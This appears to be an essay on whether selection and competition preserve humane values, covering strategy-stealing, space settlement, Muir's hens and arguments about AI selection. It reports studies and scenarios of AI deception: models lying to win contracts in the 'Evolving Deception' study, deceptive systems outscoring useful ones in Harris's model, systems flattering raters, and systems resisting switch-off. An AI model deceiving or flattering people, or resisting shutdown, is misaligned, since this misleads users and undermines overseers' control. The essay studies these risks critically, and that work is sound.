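Hanson says people now have a big mess of habits and desires that used to lead to descendants. He predicts that with enough further evolution, their successors will simply know that they want descendants and will work out how to get them. He argues that in varied and changing surroundings, an agent with one abstract goal can find the best action more easily than one with a collection of old urges.

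He expects this in any society that allows enough selection. If mobs punish people who break their rules, selection will favour those who please the mob. If a government decides who may reproduce, selection will favour those who gain influence over the government. In either case, agents would do what others demanded, but only to have more descendants.

Hanson warns that people can easily mistake having a lasting effect for evolutionary success. Suppose someone persuades thousands of people to wear purple. If wearing purple doesn't help its promoters or their other habits spread, the promoters will dwindle, and eventually purple will too. He applies the same reasoning to building a useful bridge at the expense of one's own descendants, and asks whether civilisation gains from more such acts now if it gets fewer later. Sometimes it surely does, because a bridge or an invention can keep helping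 people long after its maker's lineage has ended.

The main doubt about Hanson's prediction is whether a direct desire for descendants would work better than separate urges. Animals could not do the calculations such a desire requires, so the prediction is more likely to come true for agents that can do them easily, as future AI systems may. In a later addition to his essay, Hanson also allows for several possible equilibria, and in some of them having the most descendants happens to coincide with other things worth wanting. He thinks such an equilibrium could be hard to maintain and might drift.

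### When competition might keep recognisable values

Millidge is more hopeful, because he thinks human values are less arbitrary than people suppose. Friendship benefits individuals who may later need help, curiosity leads them to explore, and anger deters cheating. He expects a society of many AI systems to develop similar values, but only under certain conditions, and he considers how AI might change each condition.

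| What he thinks such values need | How AI systems might differ from people |
|---|---|
| Roughly equal power, so that a group can restrain any one member | Gaps in power could become very large |
| Gains from working together | Two systems with one goal each, such as making paperclips and making staplers, would have less to trade |
| A danger of cheating that agents must guard against | Systems might read one another's thoughts, leaving little need for values that exist to prevent cheating |
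| Memory and reputation | Systems may remember more and expect to deal with one another for longer |
| Good communication | They could exchange internal states directly, without using language |
| Limited ability to calculate | A system that could always work out when cheating paid would have no need for a rule against it |

Some of these differences would increase cooperation. Cooperation might continue even with a large gap in power, because a system stronger than any single rival may still be weaker than all its rivals together.

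Several readers of the talk accepted that AI systems might cooperate but doubted that this would preserve what people care about. One distinguished wanting a friend for the friend's sake from acting like a friend because it is useful. A child who is used to asking her parents for lifts soon stops when she learns to drive, and an agent that was friendly out of a similar habit would stop when friendliness was no longer useful. Another reader said that companies have reputations and keep agreements, yet a world containing only companies would be dead. A third noted that people have cooperated with others of similar power but have treated other species badly.

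Millidge accepted that cooperation among AI systems might exclude humans and might not lead to values people consider good. His argument therefore gives some reason to expect trust and alliances in a competitive future, but much less reason to expect affection, or kindness to those with nothing to trade.

He also suggests that AI systems might merge instead of competing. A reader explained how this could protect a minority. If an agent that wants staples has 1% of the bargaining power, it can merge with a larger one that wants paperclips, and the combined agent will give staples 1% of the weight. If bargaining power followed resources, the eudaemonic agents in the growth example could claim 99% of the weight at the start but only about 1% after 1,000 periods. They would do best to merge early, although rivals that foresaw their own growth would demand more weight.

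## Can agents with humane values copy the winning strategy?

The eudaemonic agents' share of resources shrank in the growth example because they spent a tenth of their income on music and parties as they went along. If they had postponed this spending and reinvested everything, as the fitness-maximisers did, they would have kept 99% of all resources. After 503 periods, they would have had 99 times as much to spend on music as they had in the example.

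Agents with almost any long-term goal, whether they want to fill the galaxy with happy people or with paperclips, have reason to gather resources first and spend them later. This strategy requires patience but no particular goal. If agents with different goals behave alike while they compete, selection can't favour one over another.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) stated this idea for a contest between people and AI systems that don't share their values. The assumption is that for any strategy such a system could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has a matching strategy that gains them about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later how to use it, which matters because people don't yet know what they want in the long run.

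"Stealing" here means copying. The word comes from a proof that the second player can't have a strategy that always wins in games such as noughts and crosses, where an extra mark never hurts the player who makes it. If the second player had such a strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then follow the same strategy. Both players would then win, which is impossible.

Suppose that AI systems with alien goals control 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. Christiano credits Jessica Taylor with the argument that people could divide into 99 groups, each as large as the AI side and each copying its strategy. By symmetry, every group should end up with the same influence, so people would keep 99% of it. By the same reasoning, if people with humane values held only 1%, perfect copying would leave them with 1%.

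People could delegate the copying. Carlsmith compares this to parents hiring a guard to protect their children, where the guard's labour serves the parents' values. He thinks human workers will be hopelessly uncompetitive once AI systems can do everything they do, but that human values might still compete if capable AI systems worked to promote them. This requires AI systems that do what people want, and Christiano considers a failure to build them the most important way his assumption could be false.

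He lists ten other ways the assumption could fail, and doubts that it is strictly true, but finds it a useful approximation. Several of the ten involve threats. An AI system that cares only about paperclips could threaten to release a plague, and people could not make the same threat back because disease would not harm it. A group with 1% of the world's resources might threaten to destroy everything unless it received half, and those who held the other 99% couldn't usefully copy that threat.

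People also care about the present. Suppose the AI side has 1% of the resources and devotes all of it to the long run, while people devote only a tenth of their 99%. The AI side then gets about 9% of the long-run influence, because it invests 1% against people's 9.9%. Christiano regards this mostly as a one-time loss. Wei Dai, commenting on the essay, objected that a one-time loss could still be much of the value of the universe. He added that people can't copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. Christiano answers that a person could ask an AI system to acquire flexible influence for them, and wouldn't need to understand how it does so. They would then depend entirely on the system being trustworthy.

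### Eudaimonians and Locusts

The researcher Carl Shulman applied the same reasoning to the settlement of space. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start spreading at the same time through an otherwise empty universe. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into homes for people with rich and happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible, and they create little welfare, or even create misery. If the two split the universe evenly and wasted nothing, the result would be half as good as a universe settled by Eudaimonians alone, so it matters a great deal whether the Locusts would instead take nearly everything.

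Shulman argued that they would not. The fastest settlers would probably be probes that fly to a star, build copies of themselves and launch them towards other stars. He estimated what humane values would cost such a probe:

1. The probe must carry an AI program, star charts and a library of technology, perhaps many exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes).
2. An instruction to create happy lives once the expansion is over might add a billionth to that data. It could simply tell the probe to obey orders that arrive later.
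3. The data may be a tiny part of the probe's total mass, next to its engines, fuel and shielding, so the instruction might slow the probe by only one part in a trillion.

Over 10 billion light years, a handicap of one part in a trillion is 0.01 light years. At close to the speed of light, the Eudaimonians would arrive less than four days after the Locusts. Uneven distances between stars or a few collisions with meteorites would matter far more. Shulman's figure is a guess, but the argument would still hold if the figure were much too low. If the handicap were a million times greater, the Eudaimonians would fall behind by 10,000 light years, about a tenth of the width of the Milky Way.

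Hardin's savings bank shows that a tiny handicap can be decisive if the competition lasts long enough. Shulman replies that the reachable universe is too small for the competition to last that long. If there were galaxies to settle for a trillion trillion light years in every direction, the Eudaimonians would eventually fall a trillion light years behind, and the Locusts would surround them. But because the universe is expanding and distant galaxies recede faster than near ones, probes can only ever reach galaxies within some billions of light years, so the race ends before the handicap matters.

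The Eudaimonians' instructions must also stay intact through all the copying. Shulman expects far fewer errors than in biological reproduction, because a probe can carry several copies of its instructions and compare them. If three copies each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of an error at a given point, the chance that two or more are wrong there is about three in a trillion.

One reader objected that a mutation in a probe's goals might still escape error correction and spread if it made the probe faster. Error correction also protects only the text of the instructions, so a system could interpret the same text differently in new surroundings, much as people kept their desire for sex after contraception let them have it without having children.

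The same reader worried that settlers might need all their resources to hold off attackers, and so never get to create happy lives. Shulman replied that distances between stars are large, and that settlers who couldn't hold a star for trillions of years could at least use its energy quickly. The reader also asked who would fund an instruction that brought them no profit. Shulman thought a huge project would attract more support if it promised something people valued than if it offered only expansion. He persuaded the reader that the first objections had been somewhat too pessimistic.

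### Burning the cosmic commons

Shulman was responding to a gloomier model from Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). In it, colonists land at an "oasis", such as a star, build up resources there and send out "seeds" to found new colonies. Hanson assumes that colonists' values vary or can change, that each colony makes its own decisions, that an empty oasis belongs to whoever arrives first, and that the process has continued long enough for selection to determine who is at the front.

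In a simplified form, the number of colonies that one oasis founds is:

new colonies = seeds launched / seeds needed for one to survive the flight

Suppose an oasis launches 1,000 seeds and one in 100 survives, so it founds ten colonies. Some colonists could pull ahead of the rest by leaving sooner with fewer seeds, or by building faster seeds that break up more often, and still found at least one colony each. Others could then overtake them in the same way, until only one seed per oasis survives on average. The colonists at the front would then have given up all their growth in numbers for speed.

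Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and mostly spares the slow-burning trunks. Colonists left behind would hurry after the front instead of building a lasting civilisation if they kept their ancestors' preferences. He offered this partly to explain why a region aliens had passed through might look empty today. His essay *The Great Filter* describes the same selection effect more simply, in which colonists who travel too slowly or linger too long become outnumbered.

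But colonists at the front could be Eudaimonians. They would behave like everyone else there and reveal their values only once they had fallen too far behind to catch up. Hanson agreed with Shulman that this could work for agents who controlled a large part of the front from the start, but warned that it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that it is easier to program self-control into a probe than to find a person with that much.

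Copying the strategy lets the Eudaimonians keep their share of territory, but both sides still burn resources. If each side burns 90% of what it settles, Eudaimonians with half the territory are left with 5% of the original resources. Shulman expects them to do better because they would stop burning resources once the extra speed gained them less than they burned. They would have no reason to burn the last stars within reach.

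The amount of selection also depends on how far each probe travels. *Space races*, which models long-range settlement, points out that Hanson's colonists travel short distances and so go through many generations. Crossing 10 billion light years takes a billion generations if each covers 10 light years, but only a thousand if each covers 10 million. If a civilisation sent its probes straight to distant galaxies, selection would have far fewer generations in which to change them.

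Colonists might agree to burn fewer resources. Hanson (2008) writes in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that whether greedy or restrained personalities prevail depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate. In a 1998 email to Wei Dai headed *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, he had already described a problem with enforcing such an agreement: if rules slowed the expansion, the resources needed to catch colonists who slipped ahead would grow roughly exponentially with their lead.

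### Does selection reward patience?

Christiano argued in 2013, six years before his essay on strategy-stealing, that selection might help people who care about the distant future. He thought this had not happened before for two reasons. Animals rarely plan far ahead, so selection has had to work through their urges. Parents also can't choose their children's values, so each generation starts with a new mixture of values. Founders of charities have a similar problem, because they must hire staff whose values differ from their own.

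Future agents might design their successors on purpose. Christiano argued that the agents who cared most about the future would then put the most effort into shaping it, and wrote that "what natural selection selects for is patience." He compared them with patient investors, who spend less and end up with most of the wealth, as the fitness-maximisers did in the growth example.

He expected narrow self-interest to lose influence over time, leaving mainly people's preferences about the long run, which seemed to him close to the moral views people already profess. He thought a future shaped by these preferences might be ten times worse by his standards than one shaped by his own values, but probably not a thousand times worse.

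Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, breaks this argument into three premises and disputes them all:

- People who care most about the future will have disproportionate influence over it.
- Their values are only modestly worse than Christiano's.
- If both of these are true, the future will be good.

He begins by granting the first premise and testing the second with the replicator equation, a continuous version of the formula for the peppered moths:

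dx/dt = x × (f − f̄)

Here x is a group's share of the population, f is the rate at which its values spread, and f̄ is the average rate. Crawford calls people who care about the distant future and roughly share Christiano's values "aligned longtermists". If they start as 1% of the population and their values spread at a rate of 1.5, while everyone else's spread at 1, they make up about 60% of the population after ten steps and eventually almost all of it.

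But fanatics care about the future too. Crawford mentions religious extremists, Nazis and Maoists, who all had a vision of how the world should be. He adds a group of fanatics that starts at 0.2% and spreads at a rate of 1.8. His equation then gives these shares:

| Steps | Aligned longtermists | Fanatics | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.2% | 98.8% |
| 5 | 10% | 9% | 81% |
| 8 | 20% | 44% | 36% |
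| 10 | 18% | 71% | 12% |
| 15 | 5% | 94% | 0.3% |

Aligned longtermists do well against the indifferent majority for about eight steps, and then fanatics displace them. Crawford argues that nobody knows which group's values will spread fastest in the long run, and he doesn't believe any group would keep a constant advantage. Impartial concern for others may be more appealing in peaceful times, but fanatical movements have often grown quickly when people were frightened and wanted a strong group to belong to.

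A group's influence also depends on more than its size. Crawford allows that aligned longtermists may reason better and compromise more readily, which would help them achieve their goals. But fanatics may be more willing to seize power and silence dissent, so even a small group of them could be dangerous.

Against the first premise, Crawford argues that people who care about the future have more reason to hesitate. They worry about how much is at stake, what their actions will cause, and whether they would still hold their values after more thought. People who care only about the near term may act boldly and still change the distant future. His example is Donald Trump's decision to withdraw the United States from the Paris climate agreement.

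This example weakens Christiano's argument less than it seems to. A short-sighted decision can affect the climate for centuries without making future people short-sighted. A person who is unsure what to aim for can also keep saving while deciding. Hesitation would matter most if somebody could make an irreversible choice before cautious people were ready to act.

Crawford objects to the third premise because people with good intentions could control the future and still fail. They might build AI systems that don't share their values, or that faithfully pursue values people would have rejected on reflection. He concludes that we should be deeply uncertain about whether the future will be good.

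Fanatics are the most serious problem for Christiano's argument. Selection for patience does not favour kind people over cruel ones, because a patient fanatic saves as carefully as a patient altruist. Christiano's optimism therefore depends on what most patient people turn out to want, and he admitted he was not well equipped to judge this.

### Will values and competition separate?

If agents can copy any winning strategy and pass on their values intact, their success no longer depends on what they value. The values of whoever holds resources at that point could then shape the whole future. If some values still give agents an advantage over others, selection will keep changing what agents want.

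The case for decoupling rests on foresight and reliable copying. An agent that foresees that a party now would leave it with less territory later can postpone the party. If its goals are stored in a separate part of its program, it can upgrade the rest without changing them. AI systems may also be able to inspect one another's minds, which would make it easier to check that a successor has the right goals.

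However, an agent that builds a better successor, rather than an exact copy, has to check that the new design still shares its values. An agent that welcomes any powerful successor can skip the check. Suppose each new design doubles its owner's resources, and takes ten months without checking or eleven with it. After 110 months, the careless lineage has gone through eleven designs and the careful one through ten, so the careless lineage has twice the resources. After 1,100 months, it has 1,024 times as much. Carlsmith also counts indifference to changes in one's values as a possible competitive advantage.

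The careless founder doesn't get what it originally wanted either, since its descendants may want something else entirely. Selection might therefore favour agents that preserve their values well enough to have descendants like themselves, but don't spend the extra resources needed for perfect copies. Carelessness would probably help most where there was new territory or technology to exploit, and least where resources were fixed.

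Current AI systems also show little sign of a separate part that stores goals. Nobody can point to where a system's goals are, so developers can't simply carry them over unchanged to a new design. Human history gives a weaker reason for doubt, since the governments that work hardest to stop people's opinions from changing have not generally been the most powerful.

This difficulty hardly arises in the models of space settlement. Shulman's probes mostly copy themselves, and Hanson assumes that technology has stopped changing. Decoupling is more plausible under those conditions than in a period when AI systems are rapidly designing better AI systems. Humane values could be lost in that period, before any probe left the solar system.

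### Rivals that enjoy paying the price

Carlsmith thinks the strategy-stealing assumption may well be false even for agents that copy their values perfectly. His main example is a rival with "locust-like" values, which treats growing and consuming resources as ends in themselves. Such a rival doesn't need to have any resources left over, whereas a paperclip maximiser needs some to make into paperclips.

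Suppose an agent reaches a galaxy and could burn all of it to claim extra territory worth half a galaxy. A Eudaimonian or a paperclip maximiser would refuse, because it would lose a galaxy to gain half of one. A locust would burn the galaxy. If the extra territory were worth two galaxies, all three would burn the galaxy. Imitation therefore fails when burning resources gains territory worth less than the resources burned. The Eudaimonian could still copy the locust in such cases, but it would lose more of what it was competing for than it gained.

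This disadvantage could be much larger than that of carrying a few extra instructions. Carlsmith imagines a locust burning a galaxy for a 1% increase in speed. Over 10 billion light years, a 1% lead is 100 million light years, or ten billion times the gap in Shulman's example. But such an increase may not be physically possible. A probe already travelling at 99.9% of the speed of light can gain only about another 0.1%, however much fuel it burns.

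An agreement would not help against a locust, because a locust likes the waste. Nor would one help an honest firm against a dishonest rival. If the locust also liked building weapons, its neighbours might have to spend more and more on defence, and it would have no interest in a treaty.

A commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought there was about an 80% chance that defence will be easier than attack in space, and estimated that ignoring locusts entirely would lose around 20% of the future's value. The second estimate assumes that locusts take almost everything if attack is easier and almost nothing if it isn't. Carlsmith is surprised at how confident people are about space warfare, with good reason, since nobody has experience of war between stars.

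The commenter was at least as worried about two other dangers. An agent with few resources might be able to trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in empty space that would destroy everything it reached. In a race to launch probes, anyone who stopped to think about what the probes should do could also be at a disadvantage.

Locusts may never exist. When questioned, Carlsmith admitted that it was slightly cheating to choose the one rival that gives good values the most trouble, and said that real competition might never produce it, which he saw as a reason for hope. But he also described how locust-like values could emerge gradually. Agents first want resources as a means to something else, and those that begin to want them for their own sake gain a small advantage. Repeated selection could then push values further in that direction without anyone designing a locust.

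### What has to be true for imitation to work

Copying the winning strategy only helps humane agents keep the share of resources they start with, so the starting shares matter first. If AI systems with alien goals gain control of most resources early, it makes little difference how well humane agents could have competed later. This makes the reliability of AI systems a more urgent question for people today than the speed of probes.

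If humane agents start with a large share, the outcome depends mainly on whether their successors keep their values and whether they can defend what they hold. Shulman's argument about the finite universe shows only that a tiny disadvantage won't have time to matter. It doesn't rule out harm from a rival that can conquer settled stars, or one that gains a large speed advantage by burning galaxies. Excluding such rivals might require some central control over competition, which has its own dangers.

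Imitation also works only for goals that can be postponed. Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible can wait ten billion years to create them and lose little. Waiting doesn't work for someone who cares about people alive now, or about particular forests and languages, because these will be gone by the time the expansion is over.

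## What happens when people do the selecting, in livestock and in AI systems?

People decide which hens, cows and dogs have offspring, so a trait can spread in these animals simply because people like it. If owners breed from friendly dogs and not from vicious ones, friendlier dogs have more offspring, and dogs become friendlier over generations. Selective breeding is the strongest evidence for the matching claim, that selection favours whatever humans consider favourable.

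Darwin began *On the Origin of Species* with cases like this. Some breeders selected animals according to a plan, which he called methodical selection. Other people changed the breed without intending to, just by keeping their best animals. Later in the book, he wrote that "Man selects only for his own good," whereas nature selects only for the good of the creature itself. The claim about nature is too strong, since natural selection can spread a trait that makes its bearers' lives worse.

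Darwin also thought people could act only on traits they could see, whereas natural selection acts on every internal organ. Breeders get the trait they choose and whatever comes with it. People who bred pugs for flat faces, for example, also got dogs that struggle to breathe.

### Muir's hens

Egg farmers want hens that lay well in shared cages, but breeding from the hens that lay the most can favour bullies, because a hen's output depends partly on how she treats the others. Suppose a bully in a cage of nine lays 280 eggs a year and pecks the other eight so badly that they lay only 80 each. Her cage produces 920 eggs, while a peaceful cage of nine hens laying 200 each produces 1,800. A farmer who picks the best individual layer will pick the bully. If the bully's daughters inherit her aggression, every hen in a cage of them will be a bully.

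William Muir, a poultry geneticist at Purdue University, selected whole cages instead. In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (1996), he described housing the daughters of each cockerel together and keeping or rejecting the family as a group. He left their beaks untrimmed, although egg producers often trim beaks to limit injuries. Yearly mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the fourth, about the same as among unselected hens living alone (9.1%). Egg output rose too:

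| Yearly figures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per 100 hens per day | 52 | 68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

Most of the gain came from hens staying alive. At the old rate of laying, hens that survived for 348 days would have produced about 181 eggs each, twice the original figure. The method probably worked so quickly because the hens in each cage were sisters or half-sisters, so whole cages differed in how peaceful their hens were.

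David Sloan Wilson, who has often retold this work, also describes individual selection, in which Muir bred from the best layer in each cage. Wilson says that after several generations, a photograph of one cage showed only three of its nine hens, which had killed the other six and plucked one another nearly bare. This is an anecdote about one cage, and Muir's 1996 figures don't measure the harm from individual selection, because they compare his group-selected hens with unselected ones. But Muir and his colleague James Craig also compared the group-selected hens with a commercial strain in group cages, and far more of the commercial hens died.

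Farmers using either method want more eggs and choose which birds breed. The results differ because one method counts a hen's own eggs and the other counts the whole cage's. So even when people control breeding, selection favours whatever raises the score they use, which can include traits they don't want, such as aggression. Selection improved the lives of Muir's hens because deaths lowered a cage's egg count, but a breeder's score won't always depend on the animals' welfare.

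### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that people would lose much of their control over which AI systems spread. Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. AI systems differ, later systems resemble earlier ones, and people copy some more than others, so Lewontin's three conditions hold.
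2. Competition leads companies and armed forces to adopt the most effective systems and give them more freedom.
3. Systems with weaker moral constraints tend to be more effective because they have more options.
4. The most widespread systems will therefore tend to be selfish.

Hendrycks imagined a company that checks its AI system's work carefully at first, then stops after months without a mistake. A less responsible company replaces the instruction "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law". If its system earns more as a result, rivals feel pressure to do the same. He expected this to happen quickly, because many generations of software could pass in one human generation.

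He also described a way for self-preservation to spread without anyone wanting it. If a business can easily switch off one AI system, but another is so built into its daily operations that removing it would be expensive, the business is more likely to keep the second. A system that only appears useful may also spread as fast as one that is useful. Developers who try to reward a system for telling the truth actually reward it for saying what people think is true, which could teach it to flatter them.

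The third step is the weakest, because customers may avoid a system they know will cheat. Hendrycks's historical evidence doesn't settle this. He pointed out that engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, whereas nobody fully understood the language models of 2023. Competition had favoured performance over transparency, but a system that is hard to understand isn't necessarily selfish.

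His definition of selfishness also makes the conclusion less alarming than it sounds. He counted as selfish any behaviour that spreads a system at others' expense, whether or not it is intended, and gave putting a person out of work as an example. By that standard, a tractor that sells well and replaces farmworkers is selfish. The claim that selection favours deceitful or power-seeking systems needs further evidence.

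Hendrycks thought no one should welcome the outcome, and proposed ways to counteract it. He criticised technologists who seemed to treat evolution as progress, such as the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who had said that humans would not remain the crown of creation and that this was all right. Hendrycks answered that evolution causes conflict and makes altruism hard to sustain, so unrestrained selection could be bad for AI systems as well as for people.

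### Are AI systems domesticated?

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but deny that this makes selfish systems likely. Dog breeding meets the conditions too, and it has often produced meek and obedient animals, because people kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding. In their view, Hendrycks defines natural selection to include breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only for selection without a breeder.

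They called a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this test, they wrote, AI systems were still domesticated, because developers decided which ones to build, release and discard. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. AI development also differs from evolution in the wild because designers borrow ideas from rival companies, replace whole designs at once, and can partly predict what a change will do.

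Boudry and Friederich add that a domesticated system need not be safe. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for lethality. The breeder's preferences determine the result, so Boudry and Friederich's argument is reassuring only about traits that breeders dislike and can detect.

In Muir's work, people completely controlled the hens' reproduction and no farmer wanted cannibals, yet choosing the best individual layers could still favour aggression. Boudry and Friederich doubt that selfish AI systems would have an advantage as long as people select for other things, such as safety and customer satisfaction. But selecting for satisfaction will likewise favour manipulation if manipulating customers makes them report more satisfaction.

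They consider the objection that a clever system could hide its motives from the people selecting it. They answer that a system which does this must already be selfish, so the objection may be circular. They also point out that a gradual, Darwinian increase in selfishness would have to continue for many generations without developers selecting against it. This is a fair reply to the worry about scheming systems, but it doesn't apply to a system that flatters people because flattery has earned good ratings, since that system needs no hidden motive.

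Competition between companies doesn't necessarily make products more dangerous either. Boudry and Friederich give the example of aviation, which became much safer while airlines competed for passengers. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, but regulators could identify specific failures, such as a reactor losing its coolant. General-purpose AI can go wrong in many more ways. People who get bad advice from an agreeable AI system may also never learn that it was bad, whereas passengers hear about plane crashes.

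Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one scenario. If AI systems "go feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing power and money, selection could produce systems that seek dominance and resist being switched off. They think that even then, intelligent systems might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. That might prevent wasteful competition, but the plans would reflect what the AI systems wanted. This would support the matching claim only if they wanted what people want.

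### What training rewards

The engineer Eric Drexler makes a related argument in *The Resource Frame*, an essay revised in January 2026. He thinks people expect capable AI systems to protect themselves because every intelligence they have met came from biological evolution. An animal must stay alive to reproduce, so selection has tied all its abilities to survival and reproduction. Developers instead adjust AI systems to predict text, answer questions or follow instructions, and none of these objectives includes the system's own survival.

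Training also differs from selection because it optimises one system's score and doesn't require rivals that leave different numbers of copies. Selection occurs when developers keep one version and discard another, or when customers adopt one product instead of its competitors. Either process can raise a score without producing what people wanted the score to measure.

Drexler says that AI systems can keep learning without having a self to preserve. For example, several copies of a system might share what each learns from its work, while developers start and stop individual copies as needed. He accepts that systems can still behave as if they wanted to survive. Language models learn from text written by people who value their lives and pursue power, and some kinds of training or profit-seeking could also encourage such behaviour. He thinks these risks come from particular design choices,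 so other choices could reduce them.

This is a good answer to the claim that intelligence always brings a drive to survive. It answers Hendrycks less completely, because the hard-to-remove system he describes spreads when businesses keep it, whatever its training rewarded. Drexler argues that he needs to show only that some capable systems can remain under control, whereas his opponents must show that none can. Showing this would refute the claim that control is impossible, but to predict what will happen, he would also need to show that people will keep choosing the controllable systems when others are cheaper or more profitable.

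Like Boudry and Friederich, he compares AI development with animal breeding, but he finds the comparison less comforting than they do. He worries mainly that people will select AI systems for pleasing them. Social media companies, for example, chose to tune their products to hold attention. The products did this well, and he thinks the results include addiction and political polarisation.

### Machines that maintain themselves

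Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen argue for a bleaker conclusion, which they call substrate-needs convergence. They imagine machines that can maintain and replace all their own parts without human help. Parts and programs would vary, and the variants whose effects help the machines persist would become more common. Machines need different conditions from people, such as huge amounts of energy and factories too hot or too sterile for human life. They argue that, over a long enough time, selection would make the Earth suitable for machines and deadly to humans, whatever goals the machines started with.

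The main objection is that capable machines could notice harmful changes and correct them. Landry and Ellen answer that no control system could track all the effects of so many interacting parts. But a control system doesn't need to predict every effect to keep the air breathable, just as a thermostat can keep a room warm without predicting the weather. To show that their conclusion is inevitable, they would have to prove that correction must eventually fail, and they have not done so conclusively. Their argument is still a reason to be cautious about letting such machines spread before anyone knows how to correct them.

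### A model of AI systems that design their successors

In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) modelled what might happen if AI systems designed their own successors while people still controlled the computers. Each program can produce various new programs, each with a certain probability, and its fitness is the amount of computing power people choose to give its descendants. A program can design a successor very unlike itself, and its lineage never returns to an earlier design, whereas biological mutations are mostly small and can be reversed.

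A program's own fitness is then a poor predictor of its long-run success. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but designs successors with a fitness of 1, while program B and all its successors have a fitness of 2. After one generation, A's lineage has 3 programs and B's has 2. After ten generations, A's still has 3, while B's has 1,024 (2<sup>10</sup>). Harris measures long-run success by the average factor by which a lineage multiplies per generation, which approaches 1 for A and is 2 for B.

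Fitness does not have to rise. If every program designs a single successor slightly worse than itself, fitness falls in every generation, and selection has no alternatives to favour. Harris proves that the population will approach the highest fitness it can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked copy". A locked copy has the same fitness as the program that made it and produces only more copies of itself.

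Locked copies preserve the success a lineage has already had. If a program with a fitness of 9 appears and all its new designs fail, its locked copies still multiply ninefold every generation, so they eventually outnumber any lineage that multiplies eightfold. But if fitness has no upper limit, a new program may be so successful that its descendants far outnumber all the earlier locked copies. Many of those descendants could be failures, and this could happen repeatedly.

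Even the highest possible fitness may not be good for people. Harris treats a program's usefulness to humans as separate from its fitness, and the two may be only loosely related. If one bad program could cause a catastrophe, a population in which nearly every program performs well might still be dangerous.

He then supposes that a program's fitness is the sum of two parts, its real usefulness and its success at deceiving the people who evaluate it. As an illustration, take one system with a usefulness of 6 and a deception score of 3, and another with a usefulness of 8 and no deception. Evaluators give the first system 9 and the second 8. If both produce exact copies in proportion to these scores and start in equal numbers, the result is:

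| Generations | Deceptive system's share | Average score | Average usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 76% | 8.8 | 6.5 |
| 20 | 91% | 8.9 | 6.2 |
| 50 | 99.7% | 9.0 | 6.0 |

Someone who saw only the scores would think the systems were steadily improving, although they were becoming less useful.

The example has only two designs, but in Harris's model usefulness and deception evolve independently, so a design that combines 8 with 3 could eventually appear and displace both with a score of 11. He proves that if the two conditions for rising fitness hold, usefulness and deception both approach their highest reachable values. People would end up with very useful systems that were also as deceptive as possible. The harm would depend on what the deception concealed.

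The result depends on deception increasing fitness, which it may not do if evaluators often detect it. If they catch the deceptive system with probability q in each generation and give it a score of zero when they do, its expected score is 9 × (1 − q). This is lower than the honest system's 8 when q is above one ninth, or about 11%, so a fairly low detection rate would be enough to favour honesty in this example. But among the deceptive systems, selection would favour those that were hardest to catch.

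Harris suggests allocating computing power by automatic tests instead of human judgement. This would remove the reward for fooling people, though systems might still exploit flaws in the tests. He also lists what his model leaves out, including communication between AI systems, alliances and responses to human behaviour. The model describes selection in the strict sense, because lineages compete for shares of a population, but it contains no data on whether deception gives them an advantage.

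### Bidders that rewrite their instructions

Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, tested whether deception helps language models win imaginary contracts. In one of their 50 scenarios, a client wants a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder would charge $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other needs 10 days but charges at least $6,500. Neither can meet both conditions, but the client sees only what the bidders say. The researchers used GPT-4o both as the client and to check the bidders' statements against the facts.

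After a five-round session, a bidder reviewed the session and rewrote its own instructions once. The researchers tried this with six models, without telling them whether they could lie. The models won between 2% and 10% of contracts before the rewrite and between 20% and 48% afterwards. They also made false claims more often. GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48%, and the share of its turns that contained a falsehood rose from 64% to 78%.

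The six models had lied in at least 84% of sessions before any rewriting, so the rewriting made an already common behaviour more common. It may also have improved their bids in other ways, since win rates rose much more steeply than lying did. The setting also made lying unusually attractive, because clients never discovered missed deadlines and bidders had no reputation to lose.

In a smaller test with three models and ten scenarios, Ying and colleagues told some bidders to win without lying. Gemini won every contract under this instruction, but the instructed bidders still made false claims in about 40% of their turns. Gemini and Kimi made more than five distinct false claims per session, while bidders without the instruction made fewer than four. The researchers attribute this difference to the extra rhetorical effort that honesty requires. But the measure counts falsehoods, so the difference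 looks more like evidence that the instruction failed, and the test provides little evidence about how truly honest bidders would do.

Strategies that encouraged lying also worked well in new situations. Gemini and Qwen won every contract in nine unfamiliar scenarios after rewriting their instructions with encouragement to deceive, but Qwen won only 67% after being told to be honest. Ying and colleagues conclude that deception is an "evolutionarily stable strategy", a biological term for a strategy that rivals can't displace once it is common. They did not test this, because their bidders had no offspring and no population changed over time. A bidder that revises its instructions to win more often is optimising. Selection would begin if, say, companies copied the instructions of winning bidders and discarded those of losing ones.

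### An update that flattered its users

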